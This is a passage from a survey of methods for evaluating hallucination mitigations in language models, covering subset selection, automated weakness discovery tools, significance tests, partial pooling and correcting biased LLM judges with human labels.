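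On two of the three other benchmarks, the gain was larger than on TruthfulQA. However, the doubled score that made ITI well known came from a different model, which wrote its own answers. Li and colleagues tested transfer only by multiple choice, where the model can't raise its score by refusing to answer and the options include a true answer. Their results therefore don't show whether the large gain in open-ended answers would carry over. Given this gap and the conflicting results in Sun's study, tuning is a plausible but not well-established cause of failed transfer.

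### Little room left on newer models

A gain can also vanish on the very same benchmark when the model improves, as the arithmetic of self-revision showed. TRACE-LD's results allow a similar rough calculation. It fixed 72 of the 318 TruthfulQA answers that Llama-3-8B got wrong, or 22.6%, and broke 88 of the 499 it got right, or 17.6%. Suppose an adapter had the same two rates on a model with a starting score of 25%, close to LLaMA-7B's:

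change = 0.75 × 22.6 − 0.25 × 17.6 = +12.6 points

That is nearly as large as DoLa's gain on LLaMA-7B. At Llama-3-8B's actual starting score of 61.1%, the same rates give a loss of 2.0 points. The gain becomes a loss once the starting score exceeds about 56%.

In practice the rates differ between models. Qwen2.5-7B started at 76.1%, well above the break-even point, and TRACE-LD still appeared to raise its score by 3.9 points, so the starting score can't be the whole explanation. Sun suggests that instruction tuning has already achieved most of the improvement that adjusting token probabilities can provide, and that fixing the remaining errors requires reasoning. Chain-of-thought results fit this idea, but the gain from chain-of-thought also shrinks as models improve, from 16 points at a starting score of 63% to 2 points at 90%.

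### Sources that are missing or don't apply

In specialised fields, whether a passage is correct can depend on place and date, a difficulty that most general benchmarks avoid. A passage about who won an election usually remains true wherever the user lives, but a legal rule may hold in one state and not the next, and a later court can overturn it. An overruled case reads much like a valid one, so a retriever that matches text by meaning may return either. Both could count as sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition.

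Magesh and colleagues compared the tools' retrieved documents with their responses and judged what had contributed to each hallucination. A hallucination can have more than one cause:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

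Lexis+ AI answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, by relying on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term. In another response, it presented a rule from the *Arturo D.* case as still valid and cited *People v. Lopez*, which had overturned that rule. A better search, with information about each case's jurisdiction and current status, could prevent both errors.

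Better retrieval would help Westlaw less, because it often found relevant documents and then misread them. One Westlaw response gave the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States*. These proportions are judgments, because the products are closed and the researchers could see which documents a tool retrieved but not which passages reached the model. Still, they suggest that the same retrieval method can fail for different reasons in two products in the same field.

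False premises explain little of the failure in this study. GPT-4 answered 20 of the 22 false-premise questions accurately, its best result on any question type, and Westlaw and Lexis+ AI each answered 16 accurately. The test may have been too easy, since ten of the questions were as absurd as the one about stolen sunlight and the graders also credited responses that reported finding no relevant source.

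However, retrieval can make a false premise harder to reject. Two questions concerned Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on both, while GPT-4 did not hallucinate on either. When asked for the judge's notable opinions, Lexis+ AI gave a real opinion by another judge. The search had probably found it because one party was named William Luther.

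## Which subsets should be measured, and how are unforeseen ones found?

The legal study could show where each product failed because Magesh and colleagues had sorted their questions by type before running the test. Anyone testing a mitigation must also choose which subsets to measure, and there are far more ways to divide a test than anyone could measure. Testers can identify some subsets from how the method works, but they can find others only by searching the results, which risks false alarms.

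### Start from how the method works

A mitigation helps only under certain conditions, so the first subsets to measure are those where a condition fails. This table applies the rule to six mitigations:

| Mitigation | What must be true for it to help | Questions where this is false |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | The document is right when it disagrees with the model | Right prior, wrong document |
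| Retrieval | The search finds a passage with the answer | Right prior, passage without the answer |
| Abstention training | The model would have got the declined questions wrong | Answerable questions the model already got right |
| Training for precision alone | The omitted claims were mostly false | Questions that need a detailed answer |
| Self-revision | The first answer was wrong | Questions with a right first answer |
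| Inference-time intervention | The model contains the right answer | Facts missing from its training data |

Most methods depend on more than one condition. Context-aware decoding (CAD), for example, also turned correct answers into wrong ones when the document was right, and someone who asked only whether the documents were reliable would have missed this. It is safer to go through the method step by step and ask what would make each step fail.

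The test also needs questions where the method should help and questions where it should make no difference. If accuracy falls even where the method should make no difference, the cause may be a general problem, such as answers in a format the scorer rejects.

### Four ways to divide a test

| Division | Cost | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Low, since many benchmarks already have topic labels | One topic contains very different kinds of question |
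| Property of the question or its context | A person or a judge has to label each question | The property tends to occur together with another, such as difficulty |
| What the model knows | Several runs of each model without the mitigation | Lucky guesses count as knowledge |
| Cause of error | Purpose-built questions, or experts who read the errors | One error has several causes |

Topics are easy to understand and match how people choose a system, but they are often too broad. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that on the MATH set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% at counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% at geometry that needs trigonometry. Topics also reveal little about why a method fails. The answer to a legal question can be wrong because the search missed a case or because the model misread the case.

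Properties such as popularity, sufficient context or a false premise are closer to the cause of failures. Most of these labels apply to every model, but some stop applying to models trained on newer data. For example, a model trained on recent enough pages may know the answer to DeclineCraft's question about copper horse armor.

Model-aware subsets, such as those in TriState-Bench, fit the mechanism best, but they need new labels whenever the model changes. They can also show an apparent loss when the mitigation has caused none. Suppose a model always gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and gets the other 400 right half the time. One run would label about 800 questions as known. If the same model answered those 800 again with no mitigation, it would get about 700 right, an apparent loss of 12.5%. Requiring three right answers out of three would label about 650 as known and reduce the apparent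 loss to 3.8%. The better remedy is to use one set of runs for the labels and a separate run as the baseline, so that the baseline shows the same drop.

Subsets based on the cause of failure are the most useful for deciding what to repair, and one way to find them is to read the errors afterwards. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026) sorts the failures of a retrieval system into five causes, with approximate counts. The largest group, about 30 failures, involved common knowledge on which the model's memory was already as good as the retrieved web pages. About 14 came from accepting a false premise and about 9 from passages that led the model off topic. Such a list suggests which subsets to test, but it gives no failure rates because it leaves out similar questions that the system answered correctly.

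People who know the field may notice causes of error that a general list omits. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), researchers judged answers about their own papers and found errors such as citations to the wrong work, failures to combine several papers, and subtle mistakes about chronology or method.

### PRISM: questions built around causes

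The other way to divide by cause is to write questions that can fail for only one reason. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built a benchmark of 9,448 such questions in 65 tasks. It has four dimensions:

| Dimension | Questions | How the questions isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge missing | 2,078 | They concern things the model is unlikely to know, such as invented entities, private information, recent news and specialised facts |
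| Knowledge error | 1,933 | They concern facts that models often store wrongly, such as common misconceptions or people who share a name |
| Reasoning error | 2,995 | The text of the question contains every fact needed |
| Instruction-following error | 2,442 | They set explicit limits on format, length or language |

Language models first screened the questions. One found a passage to support each answer, another assigned the question to a dimension, and a third scored it from 1 to 10 on accuracy, clarity and how plainly it belonged to a single dimension. Two panels of 40 experts then reviewed the questions that scored above 7 on all three. The panel for reasoning and instructions, for example, checked that a reader could reach the answer from the question alone. Of the original 33,334 candidates, 28% remained.

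Wu and colleagues used the benchmark to compare three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's instruction-tuned version, and one fine-tuned on worked solutions to the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. These are the error rates, in percent, with one example in the prompt:

| Version | Knowledge error | Knowledge missing | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 43.15 | 11.95 | 35.28 | 94.99 |
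| Instruction-tuned | 38.61 | 11.78 | 33.76 | 95.17 |
| Reasoning-trained | 67.02 | 29.56 | 61.87 | 89.09 |

Reasoning training lowered the error rate in mathematics by 5.9 points (33 questions) and raised the other three error rates by between 17.6 and 26.6 points. A developer who tested only mathematics would have reported a success. Instruction tuning reduced knowledge errors by 4.5 points and instruction errors by 1.5. Wu and colleagues also describe a loss in reasoning, but the error rate rose by only 0.18 points, or one question out of 559, which is best read as no change.

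The reasoning result doesn't show that the model lost knowledge, because the narrow training may have changed the form of its answers, as FAITH's training did, and that would lower its scores on knowledge questions too. A question designed to test memory still requires the model to read and follow the prompt, so the four dimensions can't be fully independent.

A dimension's score is also an average and, like any average, can hide large differences between tasks. GPT-4o's error rate for missing knowledge averaged 8.9% over 22 tasks. It averaged about 0.5% on the 16 tasks about invented, recent or private matters, but 31% on the six about specialised fields, which include questions drawn from medical research. A mitigation for medical questions could make those answers much worse while barely changing the dimension's score.

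Some of PRISM's labels will also become outdated. Its recent news dates from March to November 2025, after most of the tested models were trained. A model trained in 2026 may have that news in its training data, in which case the questions would test recall instead of how the model handles missing knowledge.

### Matched pairs

A subset can have a high rate of broken answers without its defining property being the cause. For example, questions with outdated documents may also concern obscure drugs, and the obscurity could be the cause. Matched pairs address this problem by comparing two questions that are identical except for one property.

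In this invented example, a hospital asks 100 questions about doses twice, once with the current leaflet and once with an outdated one:

| | Right without the mitigation | Right with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current leaflet | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Outdated leaflet | 60 | 40 | −20 |

The mitigation's effect is 30 points worse with the outdated leaflets. Both rows contain the same drugs and wording, so neither the drugs nor the wording can explain the gap.

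TriState-Bench uses this design, pairing each fact with a right and a wrong document. Another example is a math problem shown with and without a necessary number. *TRUE* (2026) extends the idea to errors in reasoning. It identifies recurring mistakes, then adds their suspected causes to problems the model solved and removes those causes from problems the model failed, recalculating the right answer where necessary. One precaution is to ask the failed problems again unchanged, since the model may solve some of them by chance.

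Changing only one thing is difficult. A new date in a passage can contradict the next sentence, which adds a second difference. This may be part of the reason CAD gained more on swapped passages than on natural conflicts. Some properties, such as a person's fame, can't be edited at all. The closest match is then the same question about a less famous person, who will differ in other ways too.

### Grouping errors by similarity

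All these subsets depend on someone thinking of the relevant property. Automatic methods search the results for groups that nobody suggested, but they were designed to find where a model is weak rather than where a mitigation made it worse. To adapt one, a researcher could take the questions the baseline got right, mark those the model got wrong with the mitigation, and search for groups with a high share of marked questions. The studies below didn't test this use.

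Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, looked for weaknesses in classifiers of images and medical signals. One of their examples is a model that detects birds but also reports birds in pictures of empty sky. Domino has three steps:

1. It turns every image into an embedding, using a model that places images and written phrases in the same space. A picture of a sky lands near the word "sky".
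2. It sorts the images into groups whose members have similar embeddings, the same true label and the same prediction. A setting controls how much the labels and predictions count. Without them, the method would group images by subject alone and mix right and wrong predictions.
3. It averages the embeddings in each group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase closest to what remains. The subtraction removes what all images of that class share.

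To test whether such groups are real, the researchers created 1,235 cases, each with a dataset, a model and at least one known weak group. These known groups were rare in the training data, lacked a feature the model had come to rely on, or had many wrong labels. Domino formed its groups on one part of the data, and the researchers checked them on another.

Domino identified the known group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For natural images, its top-ranked phrase named the group correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness. Where the model relied on a misleading feature, simply sorting images by true and predicted label worked better than Domino's grouping.

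Domino therefore missed nearly two thirds of the weaknesses, even though each case was known to contain one. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can give a false sense of security, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a method is safe.

### Searching a tree of skills

Similarity produces groups of one size, which may be too broad or too narrow. EvalTree instead arranges a benchmark's questions in a tree, with broad skills near the top and narrower ones below. It builds the tree in four stages:

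1. A language model describes the skill each question requires, without mentioning the question's details.
2. A second model turns each description into an embedding.
3. A clustering algorithm splits all the questions into groups with similar skills, then splits each group again, down to single questions.
4. A language model names each group by summarising the skills below it.

The search starts at the top of the tree. At each group, a binomial test gives the probability of a score that low or lower if the model's true accuracy were at a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 60%, 16 or fewer right answers out of 40 would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time. EvalTree reports a group only if it and all its sufficiently large subgroups score significantly below the threshold. If a model does badly in algebra overall but well in basic arithmetic, the search continues down to the weak part,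 such as abstract algebra. It stops at groups that are too small.

Zeng and colleagues checked EvalTree's results in three ways. First, they split both MATH and a collection of real user requests into two parts, built the tree on one part and measured performance on the other. Models did worse on held-out questions about the weaknesses EvalTree found than on questions about those found by two rival methods. Second, they generated artificial results with ten planted weaknesses, and EvalTree's findings usually matched the planted weaknesses more closely than its rivals' did. Third, they trained a model on new problems aimed at the reported weaknesses. Its accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as it did with problems written for mathematics in general.

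One of its findings was a fault in Chatbot Arena, a test where people vote for the better of two answers. The tree contained a group about inclusive and ethical communication in which GPT-4 ranked well below Alpaca 13B, a much weaker model. Many of the requests in that group were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Anyone who finds a subset with poor results should read its questions before blaming the mitigation.

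EvalTree can find weaknesses only in areas that the benchmark covers. If the benchmark has two questions about children's doses, no way of dividing it will give a reliable result on that topic.

### Letting a model write the questions

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) removed that limit by having a language model write new questions. In each round, GPT-4 proposes five topics, such as the timeline of the Industrial Revolution. A program finds relevant Wikipedia articles, and GPT-4 uses them to write about 50 questions and answers per topic. The model under test answers without seeing the articles. GPT-4 then receives the topics and scores and proposes new topics that should be harder. After eight rounds, the system picks a difficult topic that separates models clearly and ranks them in an unexpected order, then writes a larger set of questions on it.

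For factual subjects, AutoBencher kept only topics whose Wikipedia article had at least 500,000 views, because the search would otherwise turn up too much trivia.

The method found gaps that broad tests had missed. Google's Gemini Pro had an average rank of 6 on existing economics tests but came 16th on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. On the Permian extinction, it ranked seven places lower than expected. A full run cost about $15. The models tested are long obsolete, but the method doesn't depend on them.

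A search for low scores will also favour questions with wrong reference answers. Human checkers found that about 5% of the reference answers were wrong, rising to 6.7% in history and 7.2% in science. The best model failed 44% of the history questions and 47.5% of the science ones, so wrong reference answers can explain only a small part of these failures.

*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) looks for factual errors by starting from paragraphs that led to wrong answers, finding similar paragraphs in a large knowledge base, and testing the model on those. This is efficient when errors cluster by subject, but it may miss weaknesses on paragraphs unlike the ones it started from.

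Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, combined question writing with grouping by similarity. Their search begins with questions from an existing benchmark, such as TruthfulQA. GPT-5.2 then either moves to a topic unlike those already covered or makes small changes to an earlier question, for example by substituting another person. It can search the web and run code to check the reference answer. To decide where to look next, the system gives each branch of the search a score:

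score = failure rate so far + β × √(ln N / n)

n is the number of times the system has tried this branch, N is the number for its parent branch, and β sets how much to favour less-explored branches. Suppose N is 12 and β is 1. A branch with 5 failures in 10 tries scores 1.00, and one with no failures in 2 tries scores 1.11. The system tries the second branch next, because two tries give little evidence of how often it fails.

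ProbeLLM then describes the mistake in each failure and groups the failures by both this description and the question. Questions about different subjects can therefore end up in one group if the tested model made the same mistake on them. To name each group, ProbeLLM gives a language model a few typical failures and some less typical ones, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These rough matched pairs are found rather than constructed, and they help show where the weakness stops.

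The method found 10 groups of failures for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 19 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 4 for each from existing benchmarks. But for the five models for which the paper gives a noise rate, between 32% and 51% of each model's failures fit no group. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B failed 40% of the questions derived from TruthfulQA, but this rate doesn't measure how often users would encounter failures, because the search was designed to find them.

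Huang and colleagues also followed OpenAI's and Mistral's models across several generations. In newer models, failures formed fewer, tighter groups, often in narrow scientific subjects such as the hyperfine splitting of atomic energy levels. A list of weak subsets compiled for one model is therefore a poor guide to its successor, so developers need to repeat the search for each new model.

### Confirming a subset on fresh questions

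The main objection to all these searches is that anyone who looks at enough groups will find a bad one by chance. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever its subject. Divide 2,000 questions at random into 100 groups of 20. Each group has about a 3.2% chance of scoring 60% or less, so about three groups will do so, and the chance of at least one is 96%. A language model asked to describe the worst group will probably find something its questions have in common, even though they were grouped at random.

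EvalTree is open to this objection because Zeng and colleagues don't correct their tests for the number of groups examined. Such corrections reduce false alarms, but they don't test whether a group's description is right.

The best safeguard is to treat every discovered subset as a guess and test it on new questions written to fit its description. A group that did badly by chance will score about 80% on the new questions, like any other group. Held-out questions from the same benchmark also guard against chance, but they share the benchmark's quirks. If all the low-scoring questions have the same ambiguous wording, the held-out ones may have it too.

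The new questions must not be harder than the old ones. *ArenaBencher* (2025) prompts a language model to write questions that test the same ability at a similar difficulty and in the same format, but in different words. Whoever writes the questions shouldn't see how the mitigation answers them. Every valid question has to stay in the set, because keeping only those that cause errors would repeat the original problem.

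Matched pairs of questions make the confirmation stronger. Suppose a search suggests that retrieval turns right answers about children's doses into wrong ones. The hospital could write 200 new questions about children's doses and the same 200 about adults', then run the baseline and the mitigation on all 400. If retrieval spoils 30% of the right answers about children and 5% of those about adults, it does more harm on questions about children. If it spoils 5% of both, the original finding was probably chance. If it spoils 30% of both, the failure is serious but not specific to children.

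A subset can also fail confirmation because its description was wrong, which is probably common if other tools describe groups no more reliably than Domino. Before dropping the subset, it is worth rerunning the original questions several times with and without the mitigation. If the mitigation keeps turning the same correct answers wrong, those questions share a problem that the description missed, or their reference answers are wrong.

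## How large must a subset be before its score can be trusted?

Suppose the model correctly answers 80% of the hospital's 200 new questions about children's doses. Another 200 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score, and scores on smaller sets would vary more. The size needed depends mostly on how small a loss the test has to detect and how many answers the mitigation changes. Even a very large subset gives a wrong score if the judge grades that kind of answer badly.

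### Confidence intervals

The standard error measures how much a score would vary from one set of questions to the next. For a share p of right answers among n questions,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If testers repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true accuracy on questions of that kind.

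At 80% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about ±11 points for 50 questions and ±6 for 200, since halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions. An average TruthfulQA category has about 21 questions, so a score of 60% on it has an interval of about ±21 points. The same score on the 17 or so irrelevant-context questions in CUB's DRUID data would have an interval of ±23 points.

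This formula assumes that scores follow a bell-shaped curve, which is a poor approximation for small sets. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tests the formula on simulated results and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% for the same 20 answers. In its simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. That error is modest, so the choice of formula matters most for very small subsets and for scores near 0% or 100%.

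Related questions are a bigger problem. If the hospital writes five questions about each of ten leaflets, and the model gets all five right or all five wrong on each leaflet, the hospital in effect has 10 results instead of 50. The interval around a score of 80% is then about ±25 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a standard error formula for grouped questions that also covers cases where the results within a group are only partly related. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, this formula gave a standard error three times as large as treating the questions as independent.

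### The same questions before and after

When the baseline and the mitigation answer the same questions, a hard question is hard for both, and much of the variation cancels. With f fixed and b broken answers among N questions,

standard error of the change = √(f + b − (f − b)² / N) / N

Suppose a mitigation lowers the number of right answers on a 50-question subset from 40 to 31, a drop in accuracy of 18 percentage points. If the two runs used different questions, the 95% interval for the change would be about ±17 points. With the same questions, it would be about ±11 points if nine answers went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right, and about ±15 if 13 went from right to wrong and four went from wrong to right. Using the same questions therefore narrows the interval more when the mitigation changes fewer answers.

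McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the answers that changed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied an exact version of it to compressed language models. Take the subset with 13 broken and four fixed answers. If the mitigation made no difference to accuracy, each of the 17 changes would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like 17 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of 13 or more heads is

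(2,380 + 680 + 136 + 17 + 1) / 131,072 = 0.0245

The five numbers on top are the counts of ways to get 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17 heads, and 131,072 is 2 to the power of 17. The usual two-sided test doubles the figure to 0.049, because a result this lopsided in the other direction would have been equally surprising. This p-value is just under the conventional 5% limit.

Kübler and colleagues use the one-sided figure because they look only for losses. This choice is reasonable if the tester makes it before seeing the results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a less cautious variant called mid-p for sets of under 100 questions. Mid-p counts only half the probability of the exact result observed, and here it gives 0.031. A finding is weak if it depends on which of these versions the tester picks.

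Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model twice with the same command and no random token sampling, and 1.3% of its answers still changed between right and wrong. Tiny rounding differences in the computation can cause this. McNemar's test allows for such noise because it compares how many answers a mitigation breaks with how many it fixes. It therefore can't detect a mitigation that breaks 20 answers and fixes 20 others, so the rate of broken answers still needs a separate comparison with a rerun of the baseline.

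### The smallest loss a subset can reveal

A subset with no significant loss may simply be too small to show one. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a test would detect with a chosen probability, usually 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, an approximate formula based on Miller's is

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(share of answers changed / n)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. The table gives the result for two shares, the second being the 17 in 50 from the example:

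| Questions in subset | 10% of answers change | 34% of answers change |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | none | none |
| 50 | none | 23 points |
| 200 | 6 points | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 5 points |

"None" means that no possible loss would be detected 80% of the time, because accuracy can't fall by more than the share of answers that change. If only five answers change, the p-value is 0.0625 even when all five go from right to wrong, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. An average TruthfulQA category is therefore too small to rule out harm from a method, whatever the score.

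The 18-point fall was smaller than the 23 points in the table, so a true fall of 18 points would reach significance only about half the time. Small subsets also exaggerate the losses they detect. With 17 changed answers out of 50, a measured fall must be at least 18 points to be significant. If the true fall is 10 points, any significant fall will overstate it by at least 8. According to *evalci* (2026), Card and colleagues showed in 2020 that many standard language test sets are too small for the effects that papers report, and a subset is even smaller.

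When new questions are expensive, testers can ask each existing question several times and average the results. In one of Miller's examples, averaging ten answers to each of 198 questions, instead of one, lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repetition reduces only the randomness in the model's answers, so it can't make up for an unrepresentative set of questions.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping questions whose answers rarely change. They ran a model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, and found 5,604 that it got right every time or wrong every time. The remaining questions accounted for 86% of the answers that changed under one kind of compression. This method suits compression, which adds small errors everywhere, but it would be a mistake for many factuality mitigations. A false document can change an answer that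 the model always gets right without it, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and this method would drop those questions.

### Twenty subsets, one false alarm

At the 5% level, a test of a harmless method gives a false alarm up to 5% of the time. With 20 independent subsets, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The 50-question result, at 0.049, is far above this limit. With 17 changed answers, passing would require 15 breaks and two fixes, a fall of 26 points. Bonferroni therefore prevents false alarms but also misses real losses, especially in small subsets. Arawjo prefers less strict corrections that account for how much the tests overlap, such as the Romano–Wolf procedure, but only with at least 30 questions.

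The correction should cover every subset the tester looked at, including those left out of the paper. It needn't cover a subset the tester chose in advance because the method's mechanism predicts harm there. If the hospital had named outdated leaflets as its one main test beforehand, 0.049 would be modest evidence. The same result would be a reason to write new questions if the subset were simply the worst of 20.

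Kübler and colleagues also propose three ways of reaching one verdict over many benchmarks, which testers could apply to subsets. The pooled test adds up the fixed and broken answers from all the benchmarks and runs McNemar's test once. The largest-drop test finds the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss and simulates how often chance would produce equally strong evidence on at least one benchmark. For example, if all 20 subsets had 17 changed answers, chance would produce at least one subset with 13 or more breaks about 39% of the time. Fisher's method combines the benchmarks' p-values. In their simulations, the pooled test worked best when the loss was spread widely, the largest-drop test worked best when it affected a single benchmark, and Fisher's method was a good compromise.

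In that study, a lightly compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.11 points over six benchmarks combined. The pooled test found no significant drop (p = 0.21), but the largest-drop test gave p = 0.014 and Fisher's method gave p = 0.013. A failure hidden by the combined score could explain this, but so could chance, because the study tested 17 model versions.

### Partial pooling

Corrections make the tester more cautious about each subset but don't improve the estimates. Partial pooling improves them by moving each subset's measured change toward the average of all subsets, with noisy subsets moving furthest. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) used it to compare two classifiers over many datasets and got smaller estimation errors than by treating each dataset separately. Medical statisticians use it for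 the same reason. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes that results for patient subgroups are imprecise and that readers tend to overinterpret the extreme ones.

In its simplest form,

pooled estimate = w × subset's change + (1 − w) × average change

w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here e is the standard error of the subset's change, and s is the standard deviation of the true changes among subsets. The 50-question subset has a change of −18 points and a standard error of 7.8. If the average change is +3 points and s is 5, then w is 0.29, and the estimate moves from −18 to −3. With 500 questions and the same proportions of fixed and broken answers, the standard error would be 2.5, and the estimate would move only to −14.

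The pooled estimate of −3 is much nearer the truth if the −18 was mostly bad luck, but it hides most of the failure if the method does fail on these questions. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives the general rule that pooling is most likely to help when a group's own estimate is noisy and its true value is near the centre, and to hurt when the estimate is already precise or the true value is far away. Hidden failures are by definition far from the centre. The danger is greatest when only one of many subsets fails, because the others keep the estimate of s small, and pooling then pulls the failing subset's score harder towards the centre.

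Pooling therefore makes sense for subsets that should behave alike, such as 20 medical topics with reliable documents, but makes little sense for the correction and resistance subsets, where context-aware decoding should have opposite effects. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) describes versions of pooling for medicine that group similar subsets and pool only within each group, or that pool less when subsets differ more.

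### A judge that is worse on some subsets

Adding questions to a subset reduces random error, but not the error from a judge that grades some kinds of answer less accurately than others. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang et al., 2025) tested automatic measures of hallucination on four datasets, using answers from 37 models and labelled answers from earlier studies. Most of the measures agreed only weakly with one another, and their quality depended on the data. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, scored between 0.74 and 0.83 for agreement with the labels on three sets of dialogues, but 0.49 and 0.53 on two sets from another benchmark, about the same as guessing. A GPT-4o mini judge did best on average, but its scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.84.

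Two of the measures appeared to do well on some dialogues only because they labelled every response a hallucination and most of the responses were hallucinations. Google's early Gemma models often declined to answer, which one measure scored badly and two others scored well. Whether abstention training appears to succeed could therefore depend on the choice of measure.

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) examined five metrics for checking whether a document supports a claim. The best two had almost the same average accuracy, 77.4% and 76.2%. But on 5 of 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged as unsupported. On one set of summaries, some metrics overestimated every system's error rate and others underestimated it.

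All five metrics tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased the document heavily and to accept unsupported claims that copied most of its wording. In summaries and long answers, they detected only about half of the unsupported claims with the most copied wording. This matters because many mitigations change how closely the model follows a document's wording.

The effect on a score is easy to calculate. Let θ be the true accuracy, a the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and e the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

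judged accuracy = θ × a + (1 − θ) × e

These figures are invented:

| Kind of answer | True accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 95% | 5% | 77% |
| Heavily paraphrased | 80% | 75% | 5% | 61% |
| Mostly copied | 60% | 95% | 45% | 75% |

The judge scores short answers 16 points higher than paraphrased ones, although the two are equally accurate. Copied answers are 20 points less accurate than short ones, but the judge scores them almost the same. If retrieval turned paraphrased answers into copied ones, true accuracy would fall by 20 points while judged accuracy rose by 14.

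If a and e are the same in both runs, the judge shrinks a change but can't reverse its direction. The judged change is the true change times (a − e), so with the rates for copied answers, a true fall of 18 points would be measured as 9 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found real data in which two LLM judges ranked the less accurate model first. The judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, because both were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. In mathematics, where the models were almost level, the judges put Gemma about 4 points behind. Fiedler compared two models rather than one model with and without a mitigation, but a mitigation that changes the style of the answers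 could mislead judges in the same way.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

People can measure a and e by grading a random sample of answers from each subset. Suppose they grade 100 of the copied answers and find 60 right and 40 wrong. The judge had accepted 57 of the right ones (95%) and 18 of the wrong ones (45%). Rearranging the formula gives

true accuracy = (judged accuracy − e) / (a − e) = (0.75 − 0.45) / (0.95 − 0.45) = 60%

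With the rates for short answers, the same calculation would give 78%. It is therefore unsafe to use labels from one subset to correct another's score, or labels from the baseline's answers to correct the mitigation's. When Fiedler used one shared set of error rates for both models, the biology result got worse, with Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind.

The correction adds uncertainty because a and e are also estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes this uncertainty. If the judge graded 500 copied answers and people graded 100, the interval would be about ±16 points. The 100 human grades alone would give ±10, so the tester would do better to ignore the judge on this subset. For the short answers, where the judge is accurate, the correction gives about ±7 and the human grades alone give ±8.

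A related method, prediction-powered inference, avoids the worst of this by giving the judge less weight when it agrees poorly with people. With separate labels for each model, it put Gemma ahead in biology, though by about 14 points instead of 4.8. Arawjo recommends this method over raw judge scores, even when the judge and the human graders agree well. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, the risk of a false finding was highest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, so 20 subsets and two runs would need at least 600.

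The sample must also contain enough wrong answers. Godbole and Jia tried a correction of the same kind on news summaries, taking the error rates from the system that made the fewest mistakes. That system made so few unsupported claims that the average error in the estimated hallucination rates rose from 4.5 to 65.6 points. Adjusting the metric's cut-off until its error rate matched the human one lowered the average error to 2.3 points, but this requires a metric that gives a score rather than a yes or no.

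All these methods assume the human grades are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that graders' mistakes carry over into the judge's estimated error rates. A subset that needs expert knowledge is hard for both the judge and an untrained grader, so an expert should label it, such as a pharmacist for questions about drug interactions.

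## How should subset results be reported and turned into a decision?

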